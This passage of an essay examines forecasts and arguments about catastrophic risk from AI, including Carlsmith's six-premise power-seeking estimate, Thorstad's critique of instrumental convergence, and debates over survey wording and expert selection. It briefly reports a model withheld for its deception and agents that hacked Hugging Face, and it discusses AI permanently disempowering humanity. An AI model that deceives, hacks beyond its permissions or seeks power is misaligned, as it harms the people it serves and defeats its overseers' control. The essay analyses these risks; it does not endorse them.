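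The panel also underestimated AI on a much more impressive achievement, this time in mathematics. An early round gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. This happened four years before the deadline, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so this miss alone would prove little. It matters because so many of the other misses also underestimated AI.

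In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065.

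The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two medians gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance passes 50% at around 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI this century, but their median date was 2047. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, while experts gave it 9%. The definitions and participants differ between the two sets of forecasts, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect AGI later than experts do.

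Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, covered catastrophe again, still defined as the death of over 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

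| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the new panel's figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming a particular pace. This shows that someone can expect very capable AI within years and still think a catastrophe on this scale unlikely. It doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried, because the new panel includes many people who don't work on AI. If extinction made up the same share of catastrophes as in the tournament, the rapid scenario would imply a 2 to 2.5% chance of extinction by 2100.

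The panel thinks smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35%.

The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. That didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Such details of wording can affect both the probability forecasters give and whether the forecast comes true.

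### How wording changes researchers' answers

Surveys can reach far more experts than a tournament, but each person spends much less time on the questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Different respondents answered different versions of the question about extinction:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
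|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first outcome, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Chance differences between the groups of respondents could partly explain this, but naming a cause may also make an outcome easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large estimates. People can therefore quote either 5% or 19% from the same survey, depending on how alarming a number they want.

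All of these figures include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, as well as extinction, so they can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3%.

The dates for AGI vary even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Both questions are about what will be possible, not what companies will adopt, and an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast, and that their answers depended on whether the wording made them think of clever machines or of all the jobs people do.

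People can also be skilled at building AI without knowing the arguments about its dangers. In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people more concerned, or people who are already worried might seek them out.

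The largest wording effect appeared in a public survey that accompanied the tournament. When the institute asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage, the answers were about six orders of magnitude lower. People who see percentages may think mainly of numbers from 1 to 99, while odds may make them think of rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. The examples given with the question may also have contributed. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had a view. But even an effect a hundredth as large would change the answers by a factor of 10,000, far more than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

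## Is the risk underestimated or overestimated?

Forecasts that depend so much on the wording of the question could be wrong in either direction. Some writers argue that these forecasts are consistently too low, and others that they are consistently too high. If either group is right, we could correct an estimate without learning anything new about AI.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that very low estimates of catastrophic risk tend to be too low. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Since the reasoning may contain a flaw, the full probability is

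P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound.

Suppose someone has an argument that puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and is 99% sure of it. If the argument is wrong, they think the risk is 5%. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05%. This is about 500 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake.

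Expert calculations can contain serious errors. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. A safety analysis for a particle collider on Long Island put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each of the analysis's 30 or so steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

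Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong barely affects moderate estimates but lowers very high ones. Someone who is 80% sure of an argument that superintelligence is 99% certain to kill everyone, and who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should arrive at a total of about 81%. The correction also has little bearing on the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. A forecaster who reached that figure by weighing several arguments has presumably already allowed for some of them being wrong, and shouldn't count the same doubt twice.

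For people who give tiny estimates, the result depends mostly on the risk they would assign if their argument failed. With 0.1% in place of 5%, the total in the example falls to about 0.001%. The formula doesn't show which figure is right. Sceptics can also strengthen their case with independent arguments. If doubts about timing, motive and means each had a 10% chance of being mistaken, all three would be mistaken only one time in a thousand. However, these errors are probably related, because someone who underestimates how capable AI will become could be wrong about both timing and means.

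An obvious objection is that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, that even a tiny probability would be decisive if the threatened loss were large enough. It answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That is true, but it won't persuade a sceptic who disputes those claims.

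### Disasters that leave no survivors

People can't find evidence in their own past of a disaster that would have killed them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on the historical record are therefore too low. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happened in some past period, and let *Q* be the chance of surviving it. The probability that a survivor finds the catastrophe in the record is

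*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Half of them have no eruption. The other 500 do, and people survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their record. The true rate, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, people will never find one in their own planet's record, however common it is on other planets.

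The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the argument's arithmetic but rejects its conclusion. Long survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the argument leaves this out. Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which people survived, and the chance of surviving each eruption is still 10%. We want to know whether the true chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 or 1/11.

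| Evidence | Odds |
|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
| There was only one eruption, given that people survived | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both together | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. The combined odds are the same as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses, so survivors can estimate the risk from the record without correcting for their own survival.

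Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's history. The Martian's existence never depended on Earth's luck, so she can count our survival as evidence. People on Earth know the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason for them to conclude anything different. The objection that their survival isn't evidence, because only survivors can ask the question, rests on a disputed rule for reasoning from one's own existence, as does Grace's doomsday argument. If Thomas is right, Bailey's warning that survivors underestimate catastrophes doesn't hold as a general rule.

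This dispute has little bearing on AI, because it is about how to interpret a long record of past events, and nobody has built a superintelligence before. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that we can generally learn little about human-made hazards from deep history. Our survival so far is weak evidence that AI is safe, because earlier systems were almost certainly incapable of killing everyone.

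### Carlsmith's six premises

Without a historical record, people often estimate the risk from AI by dividing it into steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true. In simplified form, they are:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
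| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but look attractive to use, are much easier to build than ones that wouldn't | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

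The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. It isn't an estimate of extinction, since people could permanently lose power and stay alive.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Earlier arrival of powerful AI can't fully explain the increase, because setting the probability of the first premise to 100% would raise the product to only 7.9%. Someone in late 2026 might consider the second premise settled as well, since companies already compete to sell AI agents. The product would then be 9.9%, and the remaining disagreement would be about alignment and how people respond when it fails.

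Critics say that long chains of probabilities like this bias the answer downwards, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, but people find this hard to do. If they treat linked premises as independent, the product comes out too low, as it did earlier for the silent deaths of many civilisations from a shared cause. For example, if power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, much testing and regulation must have failed, so further failures would be more likely than they seem today.

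People also hesitate to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% on any premise can't get more than 53% from six premises, or 12% from twenty, even if the conclusion is nearly certain. Carlsmith discusses both problems. He adds that AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false, so his figure is a lower bound for the danger he describes. As a partial check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doubts that this removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

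Arguments for disaster can have the opposite fault of leaving out ways things could go well. An argument with few steps may depend on several unstated conditions. Carlsmith describes how early failures might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and notes that people have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power. If an argument ignores one safeguard that has an even chance of working, its estimate of the risk will be twice as high as it should be.

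Listing many routes to disaster can also inflate the total. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts models like Carlsmith's, in which several conditions must all hold, with models in which any one is enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that when people add up separate routes, slightly overestimating each one can make the total far too high. Someone who gives every scenario at least 1% will reach at least 30% after listing thirty mutually exclusive ones.

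We therefore can't tell from the number of steps whether an estimate is too high or too low unless we also know how its author chose the probabilities. For Carlsmith's estimate, uncertainty about the premises matters more than the number of steps. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the estimated risk ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

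### Thorstad on exaggerated risks

David Thorstad has written a series of blog posts arguing that many estimates of existential risk are too high. In *Blog update*, he describes the figures given by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can, as alarmingly high. He began the series with Toby Ord's estimate for climate change and later turned to Ord's estimate for biological risks in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* (Thorstad, 2023). If a writer exaggerates several risks, we have some reason to distrust that writer's figure for AI, but the arguments about AI are different and we need to examine them separately.

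Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, provides one. He challenges the usual support for Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, which is instrumental convergence. He distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would in fact pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

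Carlsmith's argument depends on the last claim, but Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't come close to establishing it. He says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might similarly want power but be unwilling to do whatever it takes to get it.

Thorstad accepts that training often produces flawed goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he argues that no known case comes close to the indifference to people that a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. A language model can explain why collecting keys misses the point. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours for use in experiments, in order to cure cancer as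 fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The distinction between the three claims is important, and people who predict disaster often move too quickly from the first to the last. The test of GPT-4o is much less convincing, because it shows that the model can identify what people consider wrong, not how a more capable agent would behave during a long task. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld partly because of its deception, could presumably have explained why deception is wrong. Still, such deception falls far short of a goal of disempowering humanity, so it doesn't refute Thorstad's main point.

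Thorstad's objections could greatly reduce the total. If they lowered Carlsmith's third premise from 40% to 10% and his fourth from 65% to 20%, the product would fall from 5% to 0.4%. But they don't require cuts that large. Carlsmith never claimed to have proved either premise, and showing that an argument is inconclusive doesn't show that its conclusion is improbable. Thorstad has said that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be extremely frightening on many moral views, including his own.

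### Who becomes an expert?

People who think AI might end humanity are more likely to study the question for a living than people who find the idea silly, so the specialists' average estimate could be high even if the evidence were weak. Carlsmith admits the people he talks to most about the subject are "heavily selected" for being concerned, and so is he. He expects this to distort his judgement in ways he can't fully correct.

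The academic literature may be similarly one-sided. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that criticism of the idea that AI poses an existential risk sometimes gets extensive media coverage, but hardly any scholarly publications develop it rigorously. Someone who reads only journals could wrongly conclude that the sceptics have no answer, because most of them haven't written one.

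Surveys of AI researchers in general reduce this problem but don't remove it. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* noted that only about 17% of the people contacted for one survey responded. If half of all researchers were worried and worried people were twice as likely to reply, about 23% of the worried and 11% of the others would respond, and two thirds of the answers would come from worried people. Nobody knows whether the real difference is that large, or even whether it goes in that direction. Busy researchers may skip a survey for reasons unrelated to their views.

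Selection is a reason to give less weight to agreement within a group, but it doesn't show that the group is wrong. People who become climate scientists probably care more than average about the climate, but their central findings are still correct. If specialists were worried before they entered the field, their worry is little indication of what the field's evidence shows. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is a more informative case, because he spent decades developing AI before he began warning about it. But such conversions can also mislead, because famous researchers who become alarmed get more news coverage than those who stay calm.

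### Ball and Bender on the AI industry

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But he shares Forlini's complaint that the warnings came with too little evidence, and blames journalists for not asking for more. He thinks Hubinger's 10% estimate had no basis. He also cites the policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who suggests that talk of extinction may, deliberately or not, hide present dangers such as fraud and deepfakes. Alarm may also work as advertising, because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful.

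Three weeks later, Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, writing that the industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate". In his view, technology companies have encouraged a myth of uniquely brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who has criticised "how expertise is being constructed" in news about AI. On this account, who counts as an expert matters more than whether the probability is 1% or 10%.

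Ball's complaint about Hubinger's number is reasonable, but a probability doesn't need a long statistical record. *Big Bang, Low Bar* cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without large trials. Experts often have to turn qualitative judgements about new dangers into rough probabilities, but they can still show their reasoning, as Carlsmith did, so that others can dispute each step.

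The resignations are hard to explain as marketing. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI, which suggests working for an AI company had made it harder to warn about them. Coxon gave up shares that were about to vest. Neither case refutes Ball's subtler claim that people in the industry have come to believe their own myth. But the idea of dangerous superintelligence isn't the industry's invention. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies from building superintelligence at all.

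AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to play the risk down. Warnings can lead to regulation, frighten customers and delay products, and OpenAI's own safety tests have already prevented one planned release. A company that only wanted to look powerful could advertise its models' mathematical proofs with much less risk to its business. This objection is weaker against Stilgoe's point than against the claim about advertising. Companies may still prefer to discuss some dangers rather than others, since a possible future extinction doesn't expose them to lawsuits as artists' copyright claims do today.

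Wording can also make an incident sound more alarming than it was. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue". Ball cites Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that AI can't be controlled, but it gives little reassurance about the people in charge of more powerful systems.

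Even if the AI industry had a strong motive to exaggerate the risk, that wouldn't show the risk is low. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% before hearing a warning from inside an AI company. If insiders would give such a warning 60% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, the warning should raise the estimate to 24%. If their motive to sound alarmed is so strong that they would warn 50% of the time even without any danger, the estimate should rise only to about 6%. Discovering the motive removes most of the increase but gives no reason to go below the original 5%. Likewise, an investor who dismisses the danger may be right even if he is protecting an investment.
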